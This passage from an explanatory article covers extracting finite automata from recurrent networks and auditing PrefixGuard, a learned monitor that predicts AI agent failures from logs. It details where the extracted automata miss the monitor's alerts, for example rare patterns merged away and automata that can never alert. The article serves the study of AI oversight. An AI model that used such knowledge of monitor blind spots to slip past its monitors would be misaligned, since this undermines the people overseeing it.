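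The table has a row for every combination of state and symbol, so it grows with the alphabet. This matters for measurements such as pressure, which have to be divided into intervals before L* can treat them as symbols. *Building a finite state automaton for physical processes using queries and counterexamples*, a master's thesis from the University of Bergen, applied Weiss and colleagues' method to LSTMs trained on such data, including simulated pressure in a drilling well. The extracted automata generally performed worse than the LSTMs, and finer intervals widened the gap. With few intervals, some automata performed better than their LSTMs.

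### A large automaton as evidence

The most striking extraction failure that Weiss and colleagues report involved an LSTM that recognises simple email addresses. A valid address has a name of letters and digits, the @ sign, a domain, and the ending .com, .net or .co.xx, where xx is any two letters. The LSTM classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. After 178 seconds, L* produced an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training set was close to chance. It produced no further automaton before the 400-second time limit.

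This automaton is useless as a summary of the network, but the search for counterexamples during extraction revealed within seconds that the network accepts 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net, none of which contains an @ sign. Random testing found no such strings in 400 seconds.

The email rule needs only 13 states, including a dead one, and L* never adds unnecessary states. A hypothesis with 134 states therefore proves that the network did not learn the rule.

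It also shows where to look for mistakes. Each of the 134 states has a different row of verdicts in the table, but the rule allows only 13 different rows. At least 121 of the rows therefore contain a string that the network misjudges, and an auditor with the written rule can find these strings by checking the table against it.

Those 121 rows may contain fewer than 121 different mistakes, because the same string can appear in many rows, divided at a different point in each. One misjudged string of a little over 120 symbols could account for all the extra states. The size of the automaton therefore proves that the network deviates from the rule, but not how often. Even this conclusion depends on knowing the right rule. If nobody knows it for predicting an agent's failures, a large automaton could equally mean that the task is complicated.

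The bracket-matching results call for similar caution. The GRU that accepted an unbalanced string had classified more than 44,000 training strings without error, and the next automaton extracted after this discovery no longer matched brackets up to any fixed depth.

Weiss and colleagues also trained a GRU to predict the next symbol in strings with three types of bracket and the letters a, b and c. Over the first 24 hypotheses, L* mostly added one new way of nesting brackets at a time and reached 26 states. The next hypothesis had 47. One of the shortest strings that led to a new accepting state was `[([a]])`, which the GRU accepted even though its brackets close in the wrong order. In the automaton, the error began after `[([`, where the letter a led to a different state even though a letter should leave the list of open brackets unchanged.

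### When networks become cheap to extract

Further training can make extraction easier even after accuracy stops improving. Merrill and Tsilivis extracted automata from an Elman network for grammar 6 after 2 and after 20 passes through the training data. The network was 100% accurate on the development set both times, but after 20 passes their state-merging method needed far fewer strings to recover the correct automaton.

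For grammars 1 to 6, the number of states before minimisation gradually fell during training, apart from some sharp temporary rises. Much of this fall came from groups of hidden vectors representing the same state moving together, which made the automaton easier to find but did not change the minimal automaton. Early in training, however, the minimised automata were also too large. Either the method had separated vectors that belonged to the same state and given them different behaviour on later input, or the network still misclassified strings that were not in the development set.

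Merrill and Tsilivis suggest that growing weights are the cause, because they push the hidden values towards −1 or 1. A network whose hidden values can only be these two numbers is a finite automaton. They found that the weights grew during training, but they present the explanation as speculative.

Van Rossem and Saxe derive a condition for the merging of hidden vectors that they observed in the parity task. Besides requiring the same output after every continuation in the training data, the two prefixes must satisfy

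C < N · Gⁿ⁻ᵐ

Here N is the number of these continuations, n is the length of the shortest one, and m is the length of the shorter prefix. G measures how much the untrained network shrinks distances between vectors at each step. It is below 1, and smaller initial weights make it smaller. C is an unknown constant that depends on the network's design. More data, smaller initial weights and longer prefixes make merging more likely.

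In the experiments, accuracy on sequences of 100 symbols changed sharply with the amount of training data and the size of the initial weights. With too little data or initial weights that were too large, the network fitted its training sequences with a complete tree and did no better than chance on the 100-symbol sequences. Otherwise, it classified all of them correctly. Van Rossem and Saxe found similar results for tasks based on random automata. The finite automaton for parity contained redundant states, but standard minimisation removed them.

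A developer who wants a monitor that is easy to extract could therefore start with small weights and keep training after accuracy levels off. But the evidence comes from small artificial tasks with correct labels. Records of real agents are noisier, and two runs that look the same to the monitor can end differently. In van Rossem and Saxe's theory, a single continuation with conflicting labels is enough to prevent two vectors from merging.

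## How much of a learned failure monitor survives in a small automaton?

Agent runs that look alike can end differently, so PrefixGuard (Huang and colleagues' agent monitor) and its DFA both predict a risk of failure instead of a verdict. This makes PrefixGuard a more realistic test of small automata than the Tomita grammars or balanced brackets.

The DFA is a paired model rather than a strict extraction, because it learns from the outcomes of past runs and not from the GRU's scores. Nothing in its construction pushes it to copy the GRU's systematic mistakes. Good predictions from the DFA would not show that it agrees with the GRU, because an automaton can help predict failure without imitating a network. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built automata with 7 to 43 states directly from agents' logs. They replayed runs through these automata and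 gave a classifier statistics for each state, including message lengths and error rates. On the dataset where it did best, the classifier gave a failing run a higher risk than a successful one 94% of the time.

### From an agent's log to a sequence of symbols

An agent's log may contain clicks on a web page, calls to a customer database, or shell commands and their output. A DFA needs a short, fixed alphabet, which PrefixGuard produces in three stages:

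1. A language model looks at sample logs and writes a parser for their format. The parser sorts each step into fixed fields, such as the action, the tool, the result and the status. The language model does this once, before training, and plays no part in the monitoring.
2. A standard text-indexing method turns these fields into a long vector that gives more weight to distinctive words and word pairs.
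3. A small neural network turns the vector into probabilities over 16 or 32 event symbols.

Nobody defines the symbols in advance. The network in stage 3 trains together with the GRU, so the symbols come to mark whatever distinctions help predict failure. The symbols can be coarse. For example, in one model for customer-service tasks, the same symbol covers both restarting a customer's phone and checking whether it can send picture messages.

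The GRU reads the symbol probabilities and gives a risk score after every step. Its target labels a prefix positive if the run fails and at most H steps remain, where H is the horizon. With H = 3, a failed run of ten steps has four positive prefixes, ending at steps 7 to 10. With H = ∞, all ten are positive, so the target is whether the run will fail at all.

After hardening, the DFA receives only the most likely symbol at each step. Training therefore includes a small penalty that pushes each step's probabilities towards a single symbol while keeping the whole alphabet in use.

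### Merging by risk

The DFA begins as a tree of all the symbol sequences in the training runs. Each node u stores nᵤ, the number of training prefixes that end there, and mᵤ, the number of those that are positive. The node's estimated risk is rᵤ = mᵤ/nᵤ, which is defined even when identical prefixes have conflicting outcomes. For example, if ten runs begin with the same symbols and three of these prefixes are positive, the node's estimated risk is 0.3.

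Two nodes u and v are compatible if

|rᵤ − rᵥ| ≤ √(½ ln(2/η)) · (1/√nᵤ + 1/√nᵥ)

where η is 0.05 in the main experiments. The same must hold for the nodes that follow u and v on every symbol they share, and so on down the tree. This is a statistical relative of the Myhill–Nerode criterion, with similar risks in place of identical verdicts.

The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how much an observed frequency is likely to differ from the true one. With η = 0.05, the square root is about 1.36, and a frequency based on n independent observations is off by more than 1.36/√n at most 5% of the time. Two nodes therefore pass if their risks differ by no more than the sum of their margins of error. Alergia, a 1994 algorithm, applies the same kind of test to how often each symbol comes next. *FlexFringe* (Verwer and Hammerschmidt, 2022) implements Alergia and other state-merging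 methods for modelling software from its logs.

| Prefixes at each node | Largest gap in risk that passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | any gap |
| 10 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 |

The algorithm keeps a set of finished states, initially just the root. It repeatedly takes the most visited node directly below a finished state and looks for compatible finished states. If it finds any, it merges the node into the one whose risk is closest to the node's own. Otherwise, the node becomes a new finished state. Verwer and Hammerschmidt explain that starting with the most visited nodes bases merges on more evidence. Each merge adds up the counts and fuses the branches that the two nodes share, so the automaton stays deterministic.

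Nodes merge unless there is evidence to keep them apart, so an auditor can miss rare patterns. Suppose ten training runs begin with an unusual series of events and nine of these prefixes are positive. The node has a risk of 0.9, but it can still merge into a heavily visited state with a risk of 0.5, because ten observations allow a gap of up to 0.43. The pattern then disappears from the automaton, although the GRU may well have learned it. With long runs and 16 or 32 symbols, most nodes deep in the tree probably have very few visits.

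After merging, a separate set of calibration runs supplies the final risk of each state:

ρ(s) = (c + 5p) / (N + 5)

N is the number of calibration prefixes that end in state s, c is how many of them are positive, and p is the share of positive prefixes overall. The formula adds five hypothetical visits with average risk to each state, which keeps rarely visited states from getting extreme values. If p is 9%, a state with two visits, both positive, gets a risk of 35% instead of 100%.

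Building the automaton took at most 16 seconds, which makes it very cheap compared with L* on a difficult network.

### Four benchmarks and 24 settings

Huang and colleagues used logs from 17 agent programs running 39 language models.

| Benchmark | Agent's work | Runs | Successful | Average steps | Horizons H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | using websites | 6,047 | 22% | 9.3 | 3, 5, 9, ∞ |
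| τ²-Bench | customer service with tools | 10,832 | 66% | 15.5 | 3, 5, 8, 12, 15, ∞ |
| SkillsBench | coding | 10,951 | 28% | 32.4 | 3, 5, 8, 16, 24, 32, ∞ |
| TerminalBench | command-line tasks | 34,397 | 32% | 36.9 | 3, 5, 8, 18, 28, 37, ∞ |

For each of the 24 combinations of benchmark and horizon, they trained the GRU with three random seeds and built a DFA for each trained network. They used about 70% of the agent runs for training and split the rest equally among choosing the best version of the GRU, calibration, and testing. Nearly three-quarters of the WebArena runs date from 2023, so the results on that benchmark mostly concern agents much weaker than current ones.

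The GRU is good enough to be worth auditing. At H = 3, its area under the precision–recall curve was 0.84 on WebArena, 0.70 on τ²-Bench, 0.59 on SkillsBench and 0.56 on TerminalBench. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general language model, scored 0.45, 0.40, 0.08 and 0.11 on the same benchmarks, in that order. It was tested on 200 sampled prefixes per benchmark, without task-specific training.

### How much of the ranking survives

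The automata averaged between 5.0 and 32.3 states, depending on the setting, and kept an average of 90.9% of the GRU's area under the curve. A constant score would have an area equal to the share of positive prefixes. Subtracting that share from both areas before dividing gives a stricter measure, which averages about 85% when calculated from the published figures. The table shows results for the shortest and longest horizons.

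| Benchmark, horizon | Positive prefixes | States | GRU area | DFA area | Kept | Kept above a constant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, 3 | 30% | 23.7 | 0.836 | 0.776 | 93% | 89% |
| WebArena, ∞ | 80% | 5.0 | 0.953 | 0.920 | 97% | 78% |
| τ²-Bench, 3 | 9% | 14.0 | 0.699 | 0.638 | 91% | 90% |
| τ²-Bench, ∞ | 43% | 15.3 | 0.855 | 0.814 | 95% | 90% |
| SkillsBench, 3 | 9% | 10.0 | 0.591 | 0.506 | 86% | 83% |
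| SkillsBench, ∞ | 77% | 13.7 | 0.967 | 0.939 | 97% | 86% |
| TerminalBench, 3 | 7% | 17.7 | 0.556 | 0.398 | 72% | 67% |
| TerminalBench, ∞ | 76% | 18.0 | 0.963 | 0.939 | 98% | 88% |

The correction matters most on WebArena at H = ∞, where five states preserve about 78% of what the GRU adds, compared with 97% of the ranking before correction. TerminalBench at H = 3 is the weakest setting by either measure. Retention on TerminalBench rises steadily with the horizon, so the automata do worst at identifying the last few steps before a failure.

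Another experiment suggests that much of the ranking is easy to preserve. Huang and colleagues trained a small memoryless network on only the symbol probabilities for the current step. In the published averages, this network had a larger area under the curve than the DFA in 17 of the 24 settings, including every setting on WebArena and TerminalBench. The latest event apparently carries much of the information about risk. The comparison somewhat favours the memoryless network, because it receives graded probabilities while the DFA receives one symbol, and because a step's record can include information about earlier events. On τ²-Bench, the DFA did better in five of six settings, so its states seem to preserve useful memory there.

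Automata for the same setting can also differ a lot in size. For WebArena at H = 3, the automata averaged 23.7 states across the three seeds, with a standard deviation of 11.8. An auditor who retrained the monitor might have to read a noticeably different automaton.

### Whether the same alerts go off

A similar ranking is not enough to show what triggers the GRU's alerts. Huang and colleagues first set the GRU's threshold so that it should raise a false alarm in at most 10% of successful runs. Using the calibration runs, they then ranked the DFA's states by how often the GRU alerts in them and kept the number of top-ranked states that gave the highest F1.

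On the test runs, these alert states covered 71% to 98% of the prefixes on which the GRU alerted. Precision was 64% to 88% on τ²-Bench, SkillsBench and TerminalBench. On WebArena it was 37% to 76%, and below 50% at every finite horizon.

The alert sets can be very small. On SkillsBench at H = 3, an average of 1.7 states covered 91% of the GRU's alerts with 82% precision. An auditor could learn roughly when this GRU alerts by inspecting one or two states, though it does not alert on 18% of the prefixes that reach them. On WebArena at finite horizons, the GRU does not alert on most of the prefixes that reach the alert states. These states merge histories that the GRU distinguishes, so they do not reliably describe what triggers its alerts.

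In runs where both models alerted, the DFA alerted later on average in some settings and earlier in others, so no fixed correction would align their timing.

Huang and colleagues wrote that the DFA in the first version, from May 2026, was "not intended to be the strongest scorer" and served to make the learned events inspectable. That version used an older merging method and needed 151 states for SkillsBench and 187 for TerminalBench. The September version, the source of all the results above, is much easier to inspect but still only partly matches the GRU's alerts.

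### Where the loss occurs

The DFA could lose accuracy because the symbols are hardened or because it has only a few states. Huang and colleagues separated these effects on SkillsBench by giving the trained GRU the hardened symbols without changing its weights. The drop from the first column to the second comes from hardening, and the drop from the second to the third comes from replacing the GRU with the DFA.

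| Horizon | GRU, probabilities | GRU, hardened symbols | DFA | Lost to hardening | Lost after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.591 | 0.556 | 0.506 | 0.035 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.591 | 0.582 | 0.523 | 0.009 | 0.059 |
| 8 | 0.628 | 0.622 | 0.549 | 0.006 | 0.073 |
| 16 | 0.723 | 0.719 | 0.661 | 0.004 | 0.058 |
| 24 | 0.780 | 0.778 | 0.718 | 0.002 | 0.060 |
| 32 | 0.808 | 0.805 | 0.751 | 0.003 | 0.054 |
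| ∞ | 0.967 | 0.966 | 0.939 | 0.001 | 0.027 |

Hardening caused a loss of at most 0.035, and almost none at longer horizons, probably because training had already pushed the probabilities towards single symbols. The second step caused a loss of between about 0.03 and 0.07 at every horizon. Huang and colleagues attribute this loss to merging, but it reflects every difference between the DFA and the GRU, including that the DFA learned from outcomes, not from the GRU's scores.

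Using event symbols to make a monitor auditable also loses some accuracy before the DFA is extracted, and comparisons between the GRU and the DFA don't show this loss. A GRU that read the text vectors directly scored slightly higher than the one that used symbols, by 0.004 to 0.024 on average, depending on the benchmark. For SkillsBench at H = 3, the score falls from 0.625 with text vectors to 0.591 with symbol probabilities, 0.556 with hardened symbols and 0.506 with the DFA.

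This breakdown comes from one benchmark. The balance between hardening and merging could differ on TerminalBench at H = 3, where the total loss was almost twice as large.

### Automata that can never alert

A DFA can also run as a monitor without the GRU, using its own alert threshold. Huang and colleagues set this threshold, like the GRU's, to limit false alarms to 10% of successful runs. With these thresholds, none of the WebArena automata raised an alert at any horizon. On SkillsBench, 13 of 21 never raised one, including all nine at horizons of 24 or more.

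The WebArena calibration set contains 136 successful runs. The rule works as follows:

1. For each of these runs, find the highest risk that the monitor gave at any step.
2. Sort the 136 values from lowest to highest and take the value in position ⌈137 × 0.9⌉ = 124.
3. Set the threshold just above that value.

At most 12 of the 136 runs can then reach the threshold. For the GRU, this guarantees that a new successful run triggers an alert with a probability of at most 13/137, or 9.5%, if every ordering of that run and the 136 calibration runs is equally likely.

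The rule works well for the GRU because almost every run has a different highest risk. A DFA has only a few possible risks, and every run that enters its riskiest state has the same highest risk. In the WebArena automata, between 15 and 62 of the 136 successful runs entered that state. Even 15 such runs fill positions 122 to 136 in the sorted list, which include position 124, so the threshold lies just above the highest risk the automaton can give and no run can trigger an alert. Lowering the threshold enough to include the riskiest state would cause at least 15 false alarms, and the rule allows only 12.

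Some automata stay silent because a risk threshold admits states strictly in order of risk. Suppose the riskiest state has a risk of 0.9 and 20 successful runs enter it, while the next has a risk of 0.8 and only eight enter it. If the limit on false alarms falls between those counts, alerting only in the second state would respect it, but no threshold can do that. Choosing alert states individually could avoid this, although Huang and colleagues chose theirs to match the GRU and placed no limit on its false alarms. Finer merging also made silence less common on SkillsBench. A larger calibration set would not help, because if 11% of successful runs pass through the riskiest state, that share stays above 10% however many runs one collects. Poor ranking is not the cause either, since the same WebArena automata kept between 93% and 97% of the GRU's area.

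One SkillsBench automaton for H = 32 can never raise an alert, because its threshold is just above 0.882, the risk of its riskiest state. That risk is estimated from 3,999 calibration prefixes, so sparse data does not explain it. But 36 of the 301 successful calibration runs entered that state, and the rule allows only 29. In one test run, an agent spent 96 steps translating a program from Python to Scala. The GRU first alerted at step 3. The automaton entered its riskiest state at step 83 and stayed there for the next three steps without alerting. A reader of the state sequence would still have seen that the run was in trouble.

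### Fourteen states on τ²-Bench

All of the τ²-Bench automata raised alerts. The next table compares the two models at H = 3, each with its own threshold. "Failures caught" is the share of failing runs with an alert before the final step. "Lead" is the share of a failing run that remains after the first alert, averaged over all failing runs, with missed runs counted as zero.

| Benchmark | Model | False alarms | Failures caught | Lead |
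|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | GRU | 7.4% | 51.4% | 3.5% |
| WebArena | DFA, 23.7 states | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| τ²-Bench | GRU | 12.3% | 99.7% | 16.5% |
| τ²-Bench | DFA, 14.0 states | 8.7% | 99.6% | 12.8% |
| SkillsBench | GRU | 9.0% | 74.1% | 5.9% |
| SkillsBench | DFA, 10.0 states | 4.0% | 38.7% | 2.9% |
| TerminalBench | GRU | 9.5% | 96.4% | 22.4% |
| TerminalBench | DFA, 17.7 states | 6.4% | 96.3% | 13.0% |

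On τ²-Bench, an automaton with about 14 states caught nearly every failing run that the GRU caught, with fewer false alarms but slightly less warning. At longer horizons, it caught slightly fewer failures than the GRU (80% versus 86% at H = 15).

TerminalBench is more surprising, because its automata had the worst ranking of all at H = 3 and still caught as many failures as the GRU. They gave later warnings, with a lead of 13% of the run compared with 22% for the GRU, or about five steps instead of eight in a 37-step run. The result also depends on the horizon and the random seed. At H = ∞, the automata caught an average of 57% of failures, with a standard deviation of 40 points across seeds, compared with 88% for the GRU.

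The τ²-Bench automaton catches the same failures as the GRU but does not reproduce all of its false alarms. The GRU's false-alarm rate is 3.6 points higher on the test set's 718 successful runs, so on average it raises a false alarm in at least about 26 runs where the automaton does not. An auditor who used the automaton to find out why the GRU interrupts successful runs would find no alert to explain in those cases.

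## Do more states, or a richer model, make the summary more faithful?

When a small automaton misses some of a monitor's alerts, adding states helps if it has too few to express what the network does. But if the risk of each state has to be estimated from noisy data, extra states can make the automaton worse.

### When there is a right number of states

When a network has learned a simple rule cleanly, agreement jumps once the automaton has enough states and then stops improving. The correct automaton for the three-failures rule has four states. If the state Two is removed, so that the alarm follows the second failure in a row, the automaton gives the wrong verdict on 360 of the 1,024 sequences of length 10. A fifth state could only duplicate one of the original four.

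Weiss and colleagues' experiments on random languages with five states and three symbols follow this pattern. Automata with about two states agreed with the networks on 63 to 67% of long sequences. Automata with five states usually agreed on all of them, and the quantised automata, with tens of thousands of states, could not improve on that.

### When every state needs data

Agent runs with the same history can end differently, so a state's risk is an estimate from the runs that reach it. Splitting a state in two removes one source of error, since the automaton no longer averages over histories with different risks. But fewer runs reach each new state, so its risk estimate is less precise.

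Suppose two histories lead to failure with probabilities 0.28 and 0.32, and equally many runs follow each. A shared state would have a risk of about 0.30, which is wrong by 0.02 for both histories however much data there is. Separate states avoid this error, but each risk is then estimated from only half the runs. A risk r estimated from n independent runs is typically off by √(r(1 − r)/n) due to chance. The table combines both errors into a root-mean-square error.

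| Runs in total | One shared state | Two separate states |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.065 |
| 400 | 0.030 | 0.032 |
| 4,000 | 0.021 | 0.010 |

Here the split helps only above about 520 runs. If the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.4, about 20 runs would be enough. Extra states therefore help when they separate very different risks or when data are plentiful.

The calibration runs for SkillsBench contain 35,562 prefixes, which is about 3,600 per state for a 10-state automaton but only 225 per state for a 158-state one. Because these prefixes come from 1,095 runs and overlap heavily, they carry less information than the same number of independent observations.

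### Ten times as many states on SkillsBench

Huang and colleagues varied the size of their SkillsBench automata by changing η, which controls how similar two nodes' risks must be for the nodes to merge. Raising η from 0.05 to 0.5 reduced the permitted gap in risk by 39%, and the automata grew from 9–14 states to 80–167. The trained GRUs and the event symbols stayed the same.

The table averages the published results over the seven horizons, with three automata per horizon. "Failures caught" uses each automaton's own alert threshold. The last column is the F1 score for agreement with the GRU's alerts, using the states that best match those alerts.

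| η | States | Area under the precision–recall curve | Automata that can never alert | Failures caught | Agreement with GRU alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12.9 | 0.664 | 13 | 19% | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 16.8 | 0.670 | 5 | 33% | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 23.3 | 0.678 | 6 | 34% | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 130.8 | 0.657 | 1 | 41% | 0.73 |

Ranking quality differed by less than 0.03 between the smallest and largest automata at every horizon, and the average stayed well below the GRU's 0.727. The best setting at five of the seven horizons was η = 0.2, which gave about 23 states. This is consistent with a few extra states separating real differences in risk, while a hundred more mostly split the data into smaller groups.

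The extra states helped the automata raise their own alerts. A larger automaton splits the riskiest state, so fewer successful runs share the highest risk and the threshold can fall below that level. The share of failing runs caught more than doubled, although the GRU caught 62%.

Agreement with the GRU's alerts was flat at first and then fell. Between η = 0.05 and η = 0.5, the share of the GRU's alert prefixes that the automata covered fell from 85% to 81%, and their precision fell from 77% to 68%. The number of alert states grew from one or two to as many as sixteen, so an auditor would have more to read and a slightly worse description of what triggers the GRU.

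This is less surprising because the automata learn from outcomes. A new state separates histories that fail at different rates, whether or not the GRU scores them differently. Building the tree from the GRU's own scores would aim directly at agreement and remove much of the noise, since the GRU always gives the same run the same score. Some variation would remain, because runs with the same most likely symbols can differ in the probabilities the GRU reads. The sweep did not test this, and it covered only one benchmark.

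### Which histories share a state

The number of states matters less than which histories they group together. Huang and colleagues compared three ways of building an automaton from the same event symbols:

- **Prefix tree:** every history in the training data keeps its own node, and nothing merges.
- **RPNI** (regular positive and negative inference), a 1992 algorithm: two nodes merge unless the result would contradict a labelled example.
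- **Risk-based merging**, the method in PrefixGuard: two nodes merge if their failure rates are statistically compatible.

The prefix tree and RPNI need a single label for each history, so Huang and colleagues used a majority vote, which discards how often each history fails. A history that fails in 30 of 100 cases gets the same label as one that never fails, while histories that fail in 49 and 51 of 100 cases get opposite labels and cannot share a state. With 100 prefixes at each node, risk-based merging allows a risk gap of up to 0.27, so it separates histories with risks of 0 and 0.30 but permits a merge between those with risks of 0.49 and 0.51.

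Risk-based merging produced smaller automata than RPNI at every horizon and took less time. On τ²-Bench, SkillsBench and TerminalBench, it also had the best average ranking and the best agreement with the GRU's alerts throughout. On WebArena, the differences were smaller and varied with the horizon. RPNI made the tree much smaller but sometimes reduced its agreement with the GRU, most clearly on TerminalBench. The unmerged tree had the most states but was not the most faithful model on any of the first three benchmarks.

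The time-limit experiment of Weiss and colleagues provides similar evidence without noisy outcomes. It used networks that had learned their languages imperfectly. They tested both the L* hypotheses and the automata read off the partition of hidden vectors that helps to find counterexamples. The table shows the averages for ten LSTMs with 50 hidden numbers, on random sequences of 1,000 symbols.

| Time limit | L* states | L* agreement | Partition states | Partition agreement |
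|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 s | 116 | 85% | 157 | 66% |
| 100 s | 178 | 86% | 163 | 67% |
| 200 s | 300 | 86% | 160 | 67% |
| 500 s | 466 | 88% | 162 | 66% |
| 1,000 s | 810 | 90% | 162 | 66% |

At 50 seconds, the partition automaton has more states than the L* hypothesis but agrees with the network far less often. The contrast is greater for GRUs with 100 hidden units, where the partition automaton has 508 states and 63% agreement, compared with 141 states and 76% agreement for L*.

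L* added almost 700 states after only about three more counterexamples, and it has to fit each one exactly, however rare the behaviour behind it. Noisy estimates cannot explain why L* gains so little from these extra states, because the network always classifies a given sequence the same way.

### Weighted automata for networks that output scores

If adding states helps so little, a different kind of model might help more. A DFA with a risk on each state can output only as many different scores as it has states, which is why so many of the PrefixGuard automata had no usable alert threshold. A weighted automaton does not have this limit.

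It consists of a list of starting weights α, a matrix A(x) for each symbol x, and a list of final weights β, with one weight per state in each list. The score of a sequence x₁x₂…xₙ is

α · A(x₁) · A(x₂) · … · A(xₙ) · β

A DFA is the special case in which α and every row of every matrix contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The product then always has a single 1, which marks the current state. In a general weighted automaton, the weight can be spread over all the states, and weights can be negative.

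A weighted automaton needs only two states to count failures without limit. The weights start at (1, 0). A success leaves them unchanged, and a failure adds the first weight to the second. After k failures the weights are (1, k), and the final weights (0, 1) give a score of k. A DFA would need a separate state for every possible count.

The minimum number of states follows from a table like the one in L*, but with scores instead of verdicts. Each row is labelled with a prefix and each column with a suffix, and each cell contains the score of the prefix followed by the suffix. A DFA needs one state for each distinct row. A weighted automaton needs only as many states as the table's rank, which is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. The table for the counting example has infinitely many distinct rows but a rank of 2. Wickramasinghe, Howe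 and Daviaud propose an extraction method based on this result in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from RNNs via iterative partitioning and spectral learning*, but have not yet tested it.

A trained network's scores are slightly irregular, so hardly any row is exactly a sum of others. The user has to decide how large an irregularity to ignore, which sets the number of states. A weighted automaton therefore has no natural size, just as a DFA has none when the data are noisy.

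Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2019), in *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, tested the approach on LSTMs. They trained each network to reproduce the scores of a random weighted automaton with 10 to 20 states, then extracted a new automaton from the network. They searched for counterexamples by fitting a regression that predicts the automaton's weights from the network's hidden vector, and using it to choose which sequences to try next.

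With one setting of the search, the mean squared error was 0.00044 on a scale from 0 to 1, or a typical error of about 0.02. The extracted automata were larger than necessary, averaging 38.2 states for 20-state originals with 15 symbols. An extraction took almost two hours on average, and a plain search through sequences in order of length did about as well in the same time. The regression had a clear advantage only when the training data left out certain kinds of sequence.

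An automaton with a small average error can still raise different alerts from the network. If the alert threshold is 0.90, a network score of 0.91 triggers an alert and an automaton score of 0.89 does not, although the scores differ by only 0.02. The search for counterexamples may also never end, and if it does, the result shows only that the search found no error above the chosen tolerance.

Weighted automata also make some checks harder. To find out whether a risk-labelled DFA can ever alert, a program only has to look for a path to an alert state. For weighted automata, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some sequence scores above a given threshold. A program can still decide whether two weighted automata with rational weights give the same score to every sequence. A reader also can't follow a run from state to state, because weights such as (0.4, −1.2, 0.7) do not place it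 in any one state.

Weights don't solve the problem of nesting either. Okudono and colleagues trained an LSTM to score balanced strings of parentheses by their nesting depth and unbalanced strings as zero. The extracted automata handled a depth of one with a quick search and a depth of two with a more thorough search.

### Interval labels for numeric inputs

Every automaton so far reads symbols from a fixed list, but many monitors read measurements such as pressure or response time. Turning these into symbols beforehand can lose information, and in the drilling-well experiments finer intervals widened the gap between the automaton and the network. A lattice automaton can label its arrows with intervals instead. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* describes how to extract one:

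1. Divide the possible inputs into a few classes, such as negative and non-negative numbers.
2. Build a tree of recorded runs. At each node, all values from the same class share an arrow, labelled with the smallest interval that contains them. For example, runs that begin with 1.4, 3.39, 1.9 and 2.3 share an arrow labelled [1.4, 3.39].
3. Merge nodes that have the same verdict and similar hidden vectors, and widen the intervals to cover the values from both.

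The method has been tested on numeric versions of the Tomita grammars, but not yet on real measurements. Grammar 4, for example, forbids three negative numbers in a row. The extracted automata had between one and four states and agreed with the networks on all test sequences. These are easy cases, because only the sign of each number matters, and splitting the numbers at zero captures it completely.

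The intervals show an auditor which values the evidence covers. The automaton is also guaranteed to accept every recorded sequence that the network accepted. But it may accept other sequences that the network rejects, and with too few recordings it may reject some that the network accepts. For example, an automaton whose only opening arrow is [1.4, 3.39] would reject any sequence that begins with 9.

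The guarantee holds in only one direction, so if rejection means an alert, as in the three-failures rule, a monitor built from the automaton may miss alerts that the network raises. If the verdicts were reversed so that acceptance meant an alert, the automaton would reproduce every recorded alert but might add false ones.

The choice of classes in step 1 can also hide a defect. If two recorded runs pass through the same classes but get different verdicts, the classes are too coarse and the user should try finer ones. But if a network's threshold is 0.5 instead of zero, only runs with values between 0 and 0.5 could reveal the error, and the recordings may not contain any.

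### Grammars for nested structure

A DFA needs new states for every additional level of nested brackets. The same happens with the language of some number of a's followed by equally many b's. L* took 400 seconds to reach automata that handle up to 20 of each, and the last few hypotheses took about a minute apiece. A context-free grammar can apply a rule inside itself, so it describes the whole language with two rules, S → ab and S → aSb.

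Yellin and Weiss (2021), in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, recover such rules from the series of automata that L* proposes along the way. In this example, the first automaton accepts ab, the next also accepts aabb, and the one after that also accepts aaabbb. Each step inserts another copy of ab between an a and a b. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Compare each automaton with the next and find the states and arrows that are new.
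2. Identify the pattern that the new part forms and the place where it attaches to the old automaton.
3. Count how often each pattern appears in the whole series, and discard any that appears only once.
4. Turn the remaining patterns and their attachment points into grammar rules.

The algorithm was tested on small LSTMs trained on 15 languages, with 10,000 example strings for each. It found a correct grammar for ten languages and a partly correct one for another. For brackets of two types, the simplest grammar has four rules, whereas a DFA needs 512 states to handle nesting up to eight deep. The algorithm produced a grammar with 12 rules, some of which can be removed afterwards.

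Three of the four failures involved alternatives, such as a bracket that can be written as either ab or cd. L* added the alternatives in separate steps, and the algorithm could not recombine them. In the fourth case, errors in the extracted automata led to a grammar that did not keep brackets balanced.

Yellin and Weiss prove that the algorithm finds the right rules if rules of this kind generated the sequence of automata exactly. But they report that "almost every sequence produced has some noise", so the proof does not cover the automata they extracted. The method also handles only some context-free languages. For example, it cannot express the language in which every string is followed by a separator and then the same string backwards.

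A program can still determine whether a context-free grammar generates any string that breaks a rule written as a DFA. But no algorithm can decide for every pair of such grammars whether they generate the same strings, so an auditor may be unable to confirm that two versions of a monitor have equivalent grammars.

The greater problem for an audit is that Yellin and Weiss want the grammar to remain correct at depths where the network fails. They judged it against the language that the network was supposed to learn. Step 3 deliberately removes irregularities that appear only once, including the network's own mistakes. Extraction from a GRU that accepts `[([a]])` could therefore produce a perfect grammar for balanced brackets. An auditor could still use the grammar to generate ever deeper test strings and record where the network first classifies one differently.

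## What can be checked on the automaton, and does the result hold for the network?

A program can answer some questions about a DFA just by searching its transition table, while no algorithm can always answer the same questions for weighted automata or context-free grammars. This is the best argument for using DFAs in an audit, provided that the answers also hold for the network.

### Searching the table

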